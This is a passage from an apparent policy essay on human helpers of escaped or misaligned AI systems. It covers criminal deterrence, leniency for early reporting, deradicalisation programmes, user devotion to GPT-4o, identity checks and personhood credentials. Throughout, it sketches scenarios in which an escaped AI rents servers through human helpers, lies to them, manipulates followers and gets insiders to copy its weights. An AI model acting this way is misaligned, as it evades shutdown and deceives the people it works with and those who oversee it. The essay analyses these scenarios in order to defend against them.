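Studies of real offenders are fairly consistent with this. David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a small drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18, even though they faced much longer sentences from that day. Longer sentences can still have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that California's "three strikes" law reduced felony arrests by around 17% to 20% among people with two strikes, who faced at least 25 years for a third. But the law is an expensive way to prevent crime, since the state has to keep people in prison for decades.

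Certain punishment doesn't always deter people either. A probation programme in Hawaii that punished every violation almost immediately with a few days in jail had impressive early results. But when Pamela Lattimore and colleagues tested the approach on more than 1,500 people across four other places, it did not reduce rearrests overall.

People also have to know about the threat for it to deter them. Gary Kleck and colleagues (2005) surveyed people in 54 large American counties and found essentially no relationship between how severely a county punished crime and how severely its residents thought it did. Many people don't know what money muling is, and a new offence of helping an AI would be even less familiar at first.

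To catch the server renter, investigators have to find the server and then find her, which is easy because the account is in her name. If they have a 10% chance of finding the server and a 95% chance of then finding her, her risk of being caught is 9.5%. Perfect identity checks would raise that only to 10%, whereas doubling the chance of finding the server would raise it to 19%. Better detection of escaped AI systems would therefore deter helpers more than stricter checks on customers who already give their real names.

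Criminal law can't deter unwitting helpers, because they don't know they are helping a misaligned AI. It should work best on the wilfully blind, who help for money and can weigh it against the risk of punishment. But they may not think the risk is high. Vong used his own passport to get jobs for someone in China, which a person who expected to be caught is unlikely to do. An AI can also reassure a nervous helper at any hour, offer to pay for a lawyer or lie about the law.

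Sympathetic helpers may be easier to deter than they seem. Many of them will have no criminal record, a job they like and a family who would be horrified by the crime. An employee of an AI developer who is tempted to widen a system's access would also know that the company keeps logs. She would be likely to get caught and would have a lot to lose, mostly her career, so a longer sentence would add little deterrence.

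Committed helpers are the hardest to deter. Some will accept prison for the sake of a cause. Others may expect the AI to win and protect them, and so not expect a trial. Criminal law is mainly useful for stopping committed helpers from helping again. The Russian sabotage cases suggest that long sentences don't always deter even people who act for money.

### Leniency for people who report early

A helper who has second thoughts cannot report the AI without also reporting herself. The harsher the law, the more reason she has to keep quiet and hope she isn't caught. This is another argument against strict liability, under which a courier who only later realised what he had delivered would have to confess to a crime to report the AI.

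Governments have tackled a similar problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity to the first member to report a cartel the department wasn't already investigating, and applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the authorities discovered more cartels just after the change and then fewer than before it. This is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then deterring new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden.

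Cartel leniency works partly because each member fears that another might report first and leave the rest to be punished. A lone server renter has no partner who might report first. The AI could have ten renters at ten different providers, but it would have strong reason not to put them in contact with each other.

Offering immunity only to the first person who reports would also work poorly. If an AI runs on ten servers rented by ten people, the authorities need to find all ten servers, so they should offer all ten people the same terms. Those terms should depend on when someone reports. Someone who reports before any serious harm could get full immunity, while someone who reports afterwards could get a shorter sentence.

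Existing laws do something like this. Britain's "defence against money laundering" protects people who report criminal money and get consent before moving it. Ukraine exempts citizens from punishment for treason if they accepted a task from a foreign state but voluntarily report it before doing any of it. The exemption gives people a reason to use the security service's chatbot even after they have said yes to a recruiter.

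Leniency may make a person more willing to start helping an AI, because she knows that she can get out later. The authorities could reduce this risk by making her give up whatever the AI paid her and by denying leniency to anyone who recruited others. Some people would still take advantage of it, but that seems acceptable if it helps the authorities find a server that nobody else knows about.

The offer would appeal most to wilfully blind helpers who have become frightened and to sympathetic helpers who learn that the AI has done something like attack a hospital. These helpers need a way to report the AI without its noticing. If it can read a helper's email, it may copy itself elsewhere before the police reach the server, so the authorities should offer a phone number and tell callers not to switch anything off or change the password until an investigator says so.

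## Can people devoted to an AI system be drawn away from helping it?

Leniency can persuade a helper who already wants to stop to come forward. Suppose the woman who rented the server does not want to stop. She talks to the AI every evening and thinks its developer is cruel to want to delete it.

She might go on pitying the AI but cancel the server, which researchers call disengagement, a change in conduct. Or she might stop believing what the AI has told her and lose the wish to help, which would be deradicalisation, a change in belief. Both terms come from work with violent extremists. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, explain that governments at first concentrated on disengagement, often through arrests or incentives, and later paid more attention to belief. Disengagement would be enough to take the server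 away from the AI, but if she still believes in its cause, she may agree to help again when it asks next month.

### Channel and EXIT-Germany

Prevention programmes approach people before they have committed a crime. The British government's Channel programme, part of its Prevent strategy against terrorism, is one of the best documented. Anyone can refer a person to the police, and schools, hospitals and councils have a legal duty to watch for signs that someone is moving towards terrorism. A specialist officer checks police records, collects information from other agencies and decides whether to send the case to a panel. The local council chairs the panel, which is made up of police, teachers, health staff and social workers.

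If the panel adopts the case, it asks the person to consent to a plan. The options include mentoring, theological guidance, education and careers help, according to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026). *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review for the Home Secretary, found that mentors usually specialise in ideology or theology and normally hold at least four to six meetings. The panel reviews progress every month, and again six and twelve months after the person leaves. A referral does not create a criminal record. People can refuse support, and the police then manage any remaining risk.

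Exit programmes help people leave a movement. EXIT-Germany, a charity that works mainly with neo-Nazis, normally waits for people to contact it. Krause and Wagner (2023) write in *Ausstieg aus dem Extremismus* that it was the first organisation of its kind in the country when it started in 2000. Some youth workers in the 1990s had tried accepting far-right teenagers as they were, which Krause and Wagner say often had the opposite of the intended effect.

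Wichmann and Benneckenstein (2018), in *Einmal Nazi, immer Nazi?*, describe the work of the charity EXIT-Deutschland as helping people break away from the far-right scene and then build a life without it. Benneckenstein is a former neo-Nazi. The charity also advises families and puts people in touch with former extremists.

### Do these programmes work?

Channel panels adopted 1,472 cases in the year to March 2025, and 1,123 of these had closed by late September. In 949 of the closed cases (85%), the person left with no further radicalisation concerns, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025).

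However, the panels make this judgement themselves, and they take on some people just to assess whether there is a problem. Many of the 949 also seem to have refused support. The same statistics record 616 people who did not consent, and the rules require panels to close such cases. Only 174 cases closed with an outcome other than "no further concerns", so if the panels followed the rules, at least 442 of the 949 people (616 minus 174) had turned the programme down.

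The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* gives a lower figure for 2024–25, with 58% leaving Channel without further concerns, but does not explain the difference. The National Audit Office found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, but said the Home Office had not done enough to evaluate it. The full report, *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), calls it "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism.

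Researchers have the same difficulty with other programmes. Lewis and colleagues looked for studies that compared people in programmes like Channel with a suitable comparison group and found none; all 47 studies they included were about how programmes operate. *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* concludes that many programmes appear to have positive effects and that relapse appears uncommon. Both reviews could be right, because relapse may be uncommon even among people who get no help.

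EXIT-Germany has reported that about 3% of the people it helped went back to extremism. But these people had already decided to leave, so most might have stayed away without its help. Andrew Silke and John Morrison (2020), in *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners*, found a similar rate among British prisoners, who had not volunteered to leave extremism. Of 196 people released after terrorism convictions between 2013 and 2019, six (3%) were convicted of another terrorist offence. The two figures measure different things, but a low relapse rate is weak evidence that a programme works.

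Low rates also make a proper trial very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relapse from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. If a programme halved relapse from 3% to 1.5%, that would be about 1,530 people with help and 1,530 without. Most people referred to Channel would never have become terrorists. If the risk were 0.1% and the programme halved it, each group would need about 47,000 people, whereas Prevent has supported just over 6,000 since 2015. Researchers would also have to withhold help from people they thought might be dangerous.

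They would also have to wait a long time. In 2014 a London school referred a pupil, Ali Harbi Ali, to Prevent. He hid his beliefs from his mentor at their first meeting, and nobody arranged the further meetings that the police had ordered. He murdered the MP David Amess in October 2021, so a study that followed him for three years would probably have counted him as a success.

Deradicalisation programmes' own assessments are not enough to show that they work. *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes 'ineffective'*, in The Week, reports that many British programmes claimed success rates above 90% before the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, studied them.

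### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Evidence about changing beliefs through conversation is much better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue with some participants against the evidence they had given, and to discuss a neutral topic with the rest.

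The arguments reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. It also appeared among people who said the theory was important to their view of the world. But only about a quarter of the participants who started as believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, so most still leaned towards the theory. The researchers measured beliefs and intentions, but not later behaviour.

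Follow-up experiments suggest that the method works because of the facts and evidence the model presents. When Costello and colleagues stopped the model from using them, the conversations lost their effect. In an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025), the conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

A third follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), is more worrying. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and it was about as good at creating belief as at reducing it. A second conversation could correct the false beliefs, but a misaligned AI would keep talking to its follower afterwards.

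Devotion to an AI could rest on claims that can be disproved. If the server renter believes that the AI loves only her, a mentor could show her the same model making the same declaration to a stranger. If she believes that its developer tortures it, she could ask for evidence from somebody other than the AI. But if she misses its company, no fact can refute that, and facts may not settle whether the AI deserves moral concern. Correcting false beliefs therefore seems more promising for followers whom an AI has lied to than for those who know the facts and still want to help. Nobody seems to have tested it on either group.

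### What devotion to GPT-4o looked like

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested online under the slogan "#keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The withdrawal brought more protests and petitions.

Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts for a paper on the *#Keep4o* backlash (2026). Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others mourned it as a companion. Lai found that OpenAI's decision to take away users' choice of model turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. The posts can't show how common such feelings are, since people who don't mind losing a model rarely write about it. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show heightened attachment covers a broader group,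 but it relies on the company's own classification of conversations.

The GPT-4o protesters legally posted messages, signed petitions and cancelled subscriptions. None is known to have stolen the model or broken into anything for it. Even so, they got OpenAI to restore the model after withdrawing it. If a popular model turned out to be misaligned, its users could delay its shutdown by the same legal means.

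Clinical data mostly concern harm to the users themselves. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions.

A few cases involve danger to others. In 2021 a man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The plan was his own, but he had discussed it with a Replika chatbot, which encouraged him.

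A lawsuit filed against Google in March 2026 describes something closer to harmful help. The father of a Florida man alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot posed as his son's conscious "wife" and sent him, armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot near Miami airport. No truck came, and the man died by suicide days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Even if the allegations are true, Gemini may have been continuing a story that the man took to be real, rather than trying to obtain a robot. He would have needed psychiatric care far more than a mentor to discuss AI with him.

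### When the object of devotion can answer back

An adult devoted to an AI might never reach a programme like Channel. Anderson reports that the median age of people referred to Prevent in 2023–24 was 16, and that schools and other educational bodies made 40% of the referrals, compared with 2% from friends and family. People who could help an AI through a bank account or a staff login at an AI company have usually left school. A partner or colleague would be more likely than a teacher to notice their devotion, but might not know whom to call.

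Prevent would be the wrong place to call in most cases, because its purpose is to stop terrorism. It also has trouble with people who fit no familiar ideology. The attacker who killed three girls in Southport in 2024 had been referred to Prevent three times, and police turned him away each time. According to the Public Accounts Committee, another parliamentary committee concluded in April 2026 that the referral system was unprepared for modern extremism.

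A mentor for the server renter would also have to compete with the AI. He might see her for an hour a week, while the AI could talk to her at any time, including straight after each meeting. Anderson warns of "disguised compliance", in which people pretend to have changed. Ali did this by himself as a teenager, and an AI could help someone rehearse. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025) lists trust and expertise among the things that help programmes run well. She is unlikely to trust a mentor employed by the developer, so an independent organisation should provide the mentor.

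A neo-Nazi who leaves the movement may lose all his friends and have to fear them, so EXIT-Germany helps people build another life. The server renter may have no group to leave and nobody to fear, but she would lose the one companion she talks to every evening. Practical help for her would mostly mean helping her find other company. Former devotees might be the best people to do this, just as former extremists help EXIT's clients. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots and for their families, already does something similar.

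Unlike a counter-extremism programme, a developer that still controls the AI system can change the object of devotion. It can make the system stop asking for help, or even have it tell its followers to stop helping. But followers may not accept the new version. When the company behind Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, many users felt that their companion had become someone else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that these users mourned the old version and valued the new one less. If a copy of the system has escaped, it can also tell its followers that the developer's version is an impostor.

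Retiring a system may provoke anger as well as grief. In April 2025, Florida police shot and killed a man who charged at them with a knife. He had a history of serious mental illness, believed OpenAI had killed an AI persona he loved, and had written about taking revenge on the company.

A developer might reduce such grievances by announcing a retirement well in advance and keeping the model's weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Such a promise would give the server renter one less reason to shelter a copy, because switching the system off would no longer destroy it. The promise costs little to keep, but there is no evidence yet that it changes what followers do.

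### Where opinion ends and help begins

Many people who care about AI systems are not extremists, and a programme that treated them as extremists would be unjust. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or otherwise matter morally. They may be wrong, but this is an ordinary philosophical position, and some AI companies take it seriously. Holding it does not mean that a person has been radicalised, and the state should not try to talk them out of it.

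The view is also far too common to be a useful warning sign. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, one in five American adults, or about 50 million people, thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Suppose that 500 of them (an invented number) would break the law for an AI. A programme that accepted referrals based on this belief would have 100,000 candidates for each person it was looking for.

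Referrals could also make matters worse. Critics have long accused Prevent of stigmatising Muslims and discouraging free speech, and a UN special rapporteur said in 2017 that it was having "the opposite of its intended effect". Anderson thinks many of the criticisms are unfair and cites a survey in which 80% of British Muslims gave Prevent at least qualified support after hearing a neutral description of it. But he accepts that mistrust of the programme can itself deter people from speaking freely. An AI system could warn its follower that people will call her an extremist for caring about it, and a referral for her opinions would then confirm the warning.

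Anderson notes that even people with hateful ideologies are often unwilling to harm anyone. Decisions to intervene should therefore be based on conduct. A reasonable rule would be to intervene when someone gives an AI system anything they know it is not allowed to have, such as a server or a login, or takes a concrete step towards doing so.

| What the person does | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Believes that an AI is conscious, mourns a retired model or campaigns for AI rights | None |
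| Gives up sleep, work or friends for an AI companion | Health care or a support group, if the person wants it |
| Promises an AI a login it is not allowed to have, or asks a colleague for one | The employer limits access, and an independent mentor offers to talk |
| Rents a server for a system that they know has escaped | Investigation, with leniency for reporting early and the offer of a mentor |

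The last response combines support with criminal law. Since January 2025, Britain's Channel programme has been able to help someone during a criminal investigation if this doesn't interfere with the case.

A threshold based on conduct often leaves very little time to intervene. Ali bought his knife five years before he used it, but renting a server takes a few minutes, and a committed helper may give no sign beforehand. For the most valuable kinds of access, an AI developer can avoid guessing who is devoted by requiring two people to approve any transfer of a model's weights, regardless of their views on AI welfare.

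## Who bears the cost of these checks?

A rule that two employees must approve any transfer of a model's weights burdens a small number of well-paid people, while identity checks at gig platforms, banks and cloud providers burden all their users. Almost none of these users will help a misaligned AI, but some will lose work, a bank account or their privacy because of the checks.

### People without documents

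If gig platforms required a passport or identity card from every client and worker, people without one could no longer use them. The World Bank estimates in *Global Progress in Identification* that more than 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. Over half are children whose births nobody registered, which leaves at most about 400 million adults.

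Lacking ID is most common in sub-Saharan Africa, where about a fifth of adults have none. In 12 developing countries, women are significantly less likely than men to have ID, and the gap is largest in Niger, at 20 percentage points. Being unable to get one service for lack of ID can also block access to others. About 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so they may be unable to use even a platform that asks only for a phone number.

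Many of these people wouldn't hire a courier through an app anyway. But online piecework can reach anyone with an internet connection, and the pay matters most to people in poor countries. Stricter checks would also exclude far more than 800 million people. AI tools can fake a photo of a paper document, so a platform worried about AI clients would prefer a digital ID that it can verify online. 2.9 billion people have no access to one.

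### De-risking

Banks also turn away people whose documents are in order. In a practice called de-risking, they refuse or close accounts for whole categories of customers to avoid compliance risk. Suppose a small money transfer firm earns its bank $2,000 a year but costs $5,000 a year to monitor. The bank can close the account without finding anything wrong, and is unlikely to face a fine for losing an honest customer.

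The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop or refuse customers. Small money transmitters, charities working abroad and foreign banks with little business suffered most. GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks along the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers who would attract extra anti-money-laundering scrutiny. The European Banking Authority reported in 2022 that de-risking affected asylum seekers and charities.

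In 2013 Barclays told many of the money transfer firms it served that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia, where there were hardly any banks and many families lived on transfers from relatives abroad. A court ordered Barclays to keep the account open temporarily, and the two companies settled the next year. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, usually delayed transfers, but only about 6% had lost an account.

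A gig platform that was liable for its clients' actions could make the same calculation as a bank. It might drop whole countries or refuse every client who uses an AI agent, even though most of those agents would be doing ordinary tasks such as booking cleaners.

De-risking can also defeat the purpose of the checks. Migrants who lose their usual money transfer firm still have families to support, so some will turn to cash couriers and informal brokers whom nobody monitors.

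### Locked out by mistake

Amazon Mechanical Turk once suspended a mother and son who worked from the same house. Its software had found two accounts at one internet address, and Amazon suspected one person of trying to take the same paid study twice. Irani (2026) reports in *Algorithms of Suspicion* that Amazon restored the accounts only after organisers from Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy project, took the case to a manager. Amazon gave the mother a $10 gift card for the two weeks' earnings she had lost.

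The rule behind this suspension, one person per account, is also an obvious defence against rented accounts. But Irani points out that moving across a border or sleeping on a friend's sofa can look suspicious too. She also explains why platforms have little reason to avoid such mistakes. Amazon loses a sale if it blocks a genuine shopper, but Mechanical Turk had more willing workers than it needed. Irani works closely with Turkopticon, which hears mainly about cases that go wrong, so her chapter can't show how common these mistakes are.

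Platforms that ask workers for regular selfies create more chances for error. Suppose the software wrongly rejects a genuine worker once in 200 checks, and she takes one check on each of 250 working days. If the errors are independent, her chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year is

1 − 0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 71%

In practice, a few workers will have problems constantly while most have none, because the same face or the same bad camera will keep causing errors. In 2021 Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, after repeated failures to match his selfies. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Uber settled in 2024 but maintained that staff had also reviewed such decisions.

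Some workers have a legal right to appeal. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give written reasons for suspending an account and, if the worker asks, to have a person review the decision and reply within two weeks. A California law on online marketplaces also requires written grounds for suspensions. But Irani notes that it exempts information whose disclosure would hinder fraud prevention, which is the information a worker accused of fraud would need to see.

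Appeals seem to succeed fairly often. In a 2025 Human Rights Watch survey of 127 gig workers in Texas, 40 had lost access to an account at some point, and platforms eventually cleared nearly half of them. The sample is small, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

A British bank that believes a customer is a money mule can close his account and file a marker with Cifas, a fraud-prevention service, whose other members can see it for up to six years. The customer may then struggle to open another account or get a phone contract. The bank needs good evidence to file a marker, but not a conviction. Someone who unwittingly passed on money for an AI agent could easily end up with one, because his account would show the same transfers as an accomplice's.

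A customer wrongly given a fraud marker can complain to the bank, and then to Cifas or the Financial Ombudsman Service, but only if they know the marker exists. Some people find out only when another bank turns them down, so the number of successful appeals would understate the number of mistakes. Since April 2026, British banks have had to give 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account opened from then on, with exceptions where they suspect serious crime.

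### Copies of passports

Firms that check identity documents often keep copies, and criminals steal them. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to hand over records of about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. That July, hackers took about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that women had sent to verify their accounts. In October the chat service Discord said that hackers who had attacked a support contractor may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users.

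If legislators made every gig platform check its clients' documents, many more companies would hold such collections, some of them as small as RentAHuman. Thefts of these documents can also weaken the checks. Malicious actors can already buy photos of people holding up their passports (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024, *Personhood credentials*), and a misaligned AI could buy them too.

Checks on behaviour collect even more data. Irani describes a patent for software that learns a user's habits, such as the order in which they open apps each morning, along with their location and microphone data. When the habits change, the user has to prove their identity again. The patent doesn't show that anyone uses the system, but a platform trying to distinguish people from AI agents would want such data, since an agent may type differently from a person and be active at all hours.

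For some people, a record of their legal name is dangerous even if nobody steals it. A government can demand a dissident's name from a platform. A sex worker who hires a driver under her working name would have to link that name to her legal one in a company's files. Someone hiding from a violent partner may not want to give an address to anybody.

Rules on address checks can make exceptions for people who need to hide where they live. Many American states run programmes that give abuse survivors a substitute postal address, and FinCEN told banks in 2009 that they could open accounts for participants without recording where they live. Legislators could make similar exceptions for gig platforms, although someone helping a misaligned AI might try to exploit them.

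### Lighter checks for smaller risks

Defenders of identity checks reply that firms can avoid many of these costs by matching the check to the risk. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, moved toward this approach in February 2025. It clarified when countries can allow simplified checks, and it stopped listing remote customers as an example of potentially higher risk when the firm has taken suitable precautions (FATF, 2025).

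Later that year FATF published new guidance on financial inclusion. Its president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, had said that most excluded people are not higher risk, but lack documents or can't afford the services. In one of the guidance's examples, Sweden's migration agency confirms asylum seekers' identities online so that banks can open accounts for them. In another, Singapore's banks offer limited accounts to people with a record of serious financial crime, monitor these accounts more closely, and must provide a way to review closures. British banks could offer something similar to people with a mule marker.

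Other countries have long used simplified checks for small sums. India lets people without the standard documents open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature, and limits withdrawals from it to 10,000 rupees a month, a little over $100.

CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial inclusion, thought a draft of the FATF guidance needed more examples of how banks identify low-risk customers and design simpler checks for them. Such examples matter because a bank that isn't sure what its regulator will accept has good reason to keep applying the full checks.

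Simplified checks for small sums would weaken security only slightly, because even a full check would not stop an AI agent from paying a courier $40 through a willing account holder. The change for remote customers is riskier. If a farmer can open an account by phone from her village, an AI system can try to do the same, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can fake a selfie with a matching driving licence.

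Legislators could also put the burden on AI agents, as the registration scheme in *How to Count AIs* would. An agent's credential would not normally reveal the name of the person behind it to the other party. But to catch agents that pose as people to avoid registering, platforms would need some way to recognise real people.

### Proving that you are a person, but not which one

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which would show a platform that a client is a real person without revealing a name. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. Nobody could link its uses at different services, even if the services and the issuer worked together. One common design works roughly like this:

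1. A woman gives an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that she is a real person, for example by showing a passport or appearing in person. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When she joins a gig platform, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that she holds a validly signed secret, which reveals nothing else about it.
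4. Her phone also sends a pseudonym for that platform, which the platform stores.
5. The credential expires after a while, and she has to renew it with the issuer.

The phone computes the pseudonym P from her secret s and the platform's name d:

P = H(s, d)

H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. She always gets the same pseudonym, P, at a given platform, so the platform will notice if she tries to open a second account or return after a ban. Her pseudonyms at different platforms look unrelated.

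With this system, the platform doesn't hold passport scans that could leak, and a dissident can use the platform without giving it a name. Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems can't forge the credentials because they can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

A credential based on government documents would exclude people who have none, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, some of which could rely on biometrics or on people vouching for each other. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID, an existing system that scans people's eyes. The paper says it does not endorse any particular system.

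### Lending a credential to an AI

The credential shows that a real person opened an account, but not who uses it afterwards. A willing helper can verify an account and then give an AI system the password. Adler and colleagues want people to use their credentials to vouch for AI assistants, so a platform that noticed an agent using a verified account might see nothing wrong.

They also warn that "authentication farms" could emerge, in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly warns of a "grotesque market" in which AI systems try to acquire authenticity from the most vulnerable people. The trade in Outlier accounts suggests that many people would sell their verified accounts.

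Adler and colleagues reply that credentials still limit how many accounts anyone can control. If a platform allows one account per credential and accepts three issuers, an AI that wants 100 accounts there must borrow credentials from at least 34 people. This limit would have hampered the agent in AISI's test that invented several people to put pressure on one maintainer, but it would hardly hinder an AI that needs only one account.

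Personhood credentials also give up the main benefit of identity checks against willing helpers, a record of who they are. If police trace a harmful job to an account, the platform can ban the pseudonym but can't name the person. Adler and colleagues accept that someone wanting to sue over harm done by an agent would need more than a personhood credential. The credentials therefore seem suitable for hiring a courier, but not for opening a bank account or renting a powerful server.

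A ban that nobody can evade also makes mistakes more serious. Someone who sold her only credential for $20 might never get back onto the platform. A worker who had done nothing wrong, like the mother on Mechanical Turk, might also be banned permanently unless she won an appeal.

### A test of proportionality

A check is proportionate if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes, or

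k × H > n × c + w × L + e × D

Here k is the number of harmful tasks the check prevents, and H is the average harm from each. The n people who undergo the check each bear a cost of c. The check wrongly refuses w people, who lose L each, and breaches expose e people, who lose D each.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million clients post the 10 million tasks from the earlier example, 100 of which serve a harmful AI. The checks cost $3 per client in fees and time, and wrongly refuse 1% of clients, who lose an average of $200 each. There is a 2% chance that a breach exposes all the records, at a cost of $50 per person. The checks prevent 30 of the harmful tasks. In the other 70 cases, the AI borrows an account or goes elsewhere.

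The platform could instead check only the 1% of clients who make the riskiest requests, such as asking to use a worker's account. Suppose this prevents 15 harmful tasks.

| | Check every client | Check the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| People wrongly refused | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected number exposed by breaches | 20,000 | 200 |
| Total cost | $6 million | $60,000 |
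| Harmful tasks prevented | 30 | 15 |
| Average harm at which the check breaks even | $200,000 | $4,000 |

Checking everybody prevents 15 more harmful tasks than the targeted check, at an extra cost of $5.94 million, or $396,000 for each additional task prevented. If harmful tasks are mostly small frauds, this is far too expensive. But if one in 1,000 contributes to a disaster costing $1 billion, the average harm is at least $1 million, and checking everyone would be worth it.

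Most of these inputs are unknown. Nobody has counted the tasks that serve misaligned AI systems, and nobody knows how many of those systems would get around a check. The average harm depends mainly on rare disasters that have not happened yet. Outsiders rarely learn how many of a platform's refusals were wrong. The harm from a breach also varies greatly, since a stolen address might lead to junk mail for one person and a visit from a violent ex-husband for another.

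Legislators could fill some of these gaps fairly cheaply by requiring platforms to publish the number of refusals, appeals and successful appeals. They could also have platforms try a new check on a random sample of clients first, which would show how many honest people it turned away.

The test also counts $200 lost by a software company the same as $200 that a cleaner needed for rent. Irani suggests that platforms could compensate workers for mistaken suspensions, based on their past earnings and the time they spent getting their accounts back. Under such a rule, the mother would have received at least two weeks' pay, and Amazon would have had a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

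## Does treating these cases as misuse bring better enforcement tools?

Police and courts have much stronger powers than a gig platform, but they mostly use them against people suspected of crimes. One way to use those powers against a misaligned AI is to treat its case as misuse, with a helper or user as the offender and the AI as the tool. This is sometimes accurate, since a committed helper may be as guilty as a hacker. In other cases nobody meant any harm, and police could spend weeks looking for an offender who doesn't exist.

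### What each tool needs

| Tool | Suspect | Intent | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Not necessarily | Signs of a crime, which usually involves intent | The court's own country, for the most part |
| Freezing money | Not for some orders | Suspicion that the money is linked to a crime | Wherever the bank or coin issuer will obey |
| Extradition | A named person | Whatever the offence requires | Countries with a treaty or similar arrangement |
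| Account ban | Only an account | None | Anywhere the company operates |
| Developer's threat report | Only an account | The developer's view that the user was malicious | Anywhere the developer can see the logs |

American police can get a search warrant without knowing whom they are looking for, as long as they show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular place holds evidence of a crime. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. The FBI had a court's permission and didn't need to catch the hackers first. Federal rules also let judges approve remote searches of computers whose location has been hidden by technical means, which would help investigators search the computers of an AI that uses Tor.

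Investigators therefore don't have to decide at the start whether a person or an AI broke into a hospital's computers. The break-in looks like a crime, and that is normally enough to begin. If they later learn that an AI acted alone, a lawyer could argue that there was no crime, because no person had the required intent, and that there is no basis for further warrants.

Authorities can also freeze or seize some money without prosecuting anyone. British police can ask magistrates to freeze a bank account holding at least £1,000 if they reasonably suspect that the money comes from crime or that someone intends to use it for crime. American prosecutors can sue the property itself, as in *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. An AI system that no court can try could still lose its money this way, although prosecutors would have to link the money to a crime.

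Extradition applies only to people. Polish police arrested Didenko, who ran the Upworksell account market, and Poland extradited him to the United States for trial. With a model, one country can instead ask another to seize the server it runs on.

AI developers can ban an account within minutes under their own terms of service. Some also publish threat reports about malicious users they have banned. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began these reports in February 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a detector for similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities.

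These reports help other companies recognise the same criminals, but they describe what a user did wrong. If an agent hires a courier for a purpose its user doesn't know about, there is no malicious user to describe, and banning the user punishes the person best placed to explain what happened. The developer also can't see what a downloaded model does on somebody's private server.

### A courier, a sympathiser and an insider

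Whether treating a case as misuse brings better enforcement tools depends largely on the helper, as three cases show. In the first, an AI agent uses its user's account to hire a courier, who delivers a stolen hard drive without knowing what it is. In the second, a woman who pities an escaped AI pays for its server. In the third, an employee of an AI developer shares the AI's aim and copies its weights for it.

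| Helper | What police gain by treating it as misuse | Whom they could charge | What still needs technical repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | A warrant for the client's messages | Probably nobody | The fault that led the agent to exceed its instructions |
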